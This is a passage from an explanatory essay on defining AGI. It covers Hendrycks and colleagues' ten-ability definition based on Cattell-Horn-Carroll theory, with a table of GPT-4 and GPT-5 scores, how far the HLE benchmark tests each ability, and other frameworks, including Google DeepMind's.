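The disagreement is partly about what AGI means. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on human intelligence tests, which already has a definition of it. To address this, Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition of AGI on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Their definition covers ten broad abilities, worth up to ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

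Four of the HLE organizers, including Hendrycks, helped write the definition, so it shows what some of the exam's makers think the exam leaves out. The table gives the published scores, and its last column is a rough judgement of how far HLE tests each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Does HLE test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Partly, at specialist level |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reading only |
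| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Partly |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Indirectly |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | No |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Partly |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Partly, in about 14% of questions |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | No |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | No |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

HLE does not test three of the ten abilities, which are together worth 30 points. Even where HLE and the list of abilities overlap, they test different things. The list's general knowledge questions include what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. A model could answer an HLE question about hummingbird tendons and still get these wrong.

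The paper came out before the December version of Deep Think and doesn't score it. Deep Think's extra thinking might have earned more points for reasoning than GPT-5, but it would not help with speed, and there is no reason to expect it to help with storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still be badly impaired if it scored zero on long-term memory, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

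They also acknowledge that equal weights are a choice. Someone who thinks knowledge and reasoning are most of intelligence might give 20 points to each of the first four abilities in the table and divide the remaining 20 among the other six. This would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 79, and neither weighting is obviously wrong. Both scores are below 100, as any score must be when GPT-5 gets a zero on an ability that has some weight.

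A score of 100 requires mastering everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies, so many educated adults would fall short.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this type of definition highly for its tested methods and clear comparison group. Under such a definition, the systems tested in 2025 were not AGI, because they did not match an educated adult across the whole range of abilities. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. HLE has the same limitation, since every question is a prompt.

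Some other definitions of AGI don't depend on exam scores. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A system could meet that definition and still fail HLE. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

Google DeepMind published its own framework five weeks after the Deep Think announcement. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) wrote that empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence are lacking. They evidently did not think HLE filled that gap, although their company had announced a record on it. Both also worked on *Humanity's First Exam*.

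Endigest, a service that publishes AI-written summaries, lists the framework's ten abilities as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Researchers would test a system on each ability, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people, and see where the system falls in the range of human results. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

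The 48.4% looks very different depending on the comparison group. A representative sample of adults would probably score only slightly above the roughly 5% expected from guessing on HLE, so Deep Think would rank above nearly all of them. That ranking would be strong evidence about its memory for facts and some evidence about its reasoning and problem solving, but no evidence about its social cognition or whether it could learn a new job over several weeks.
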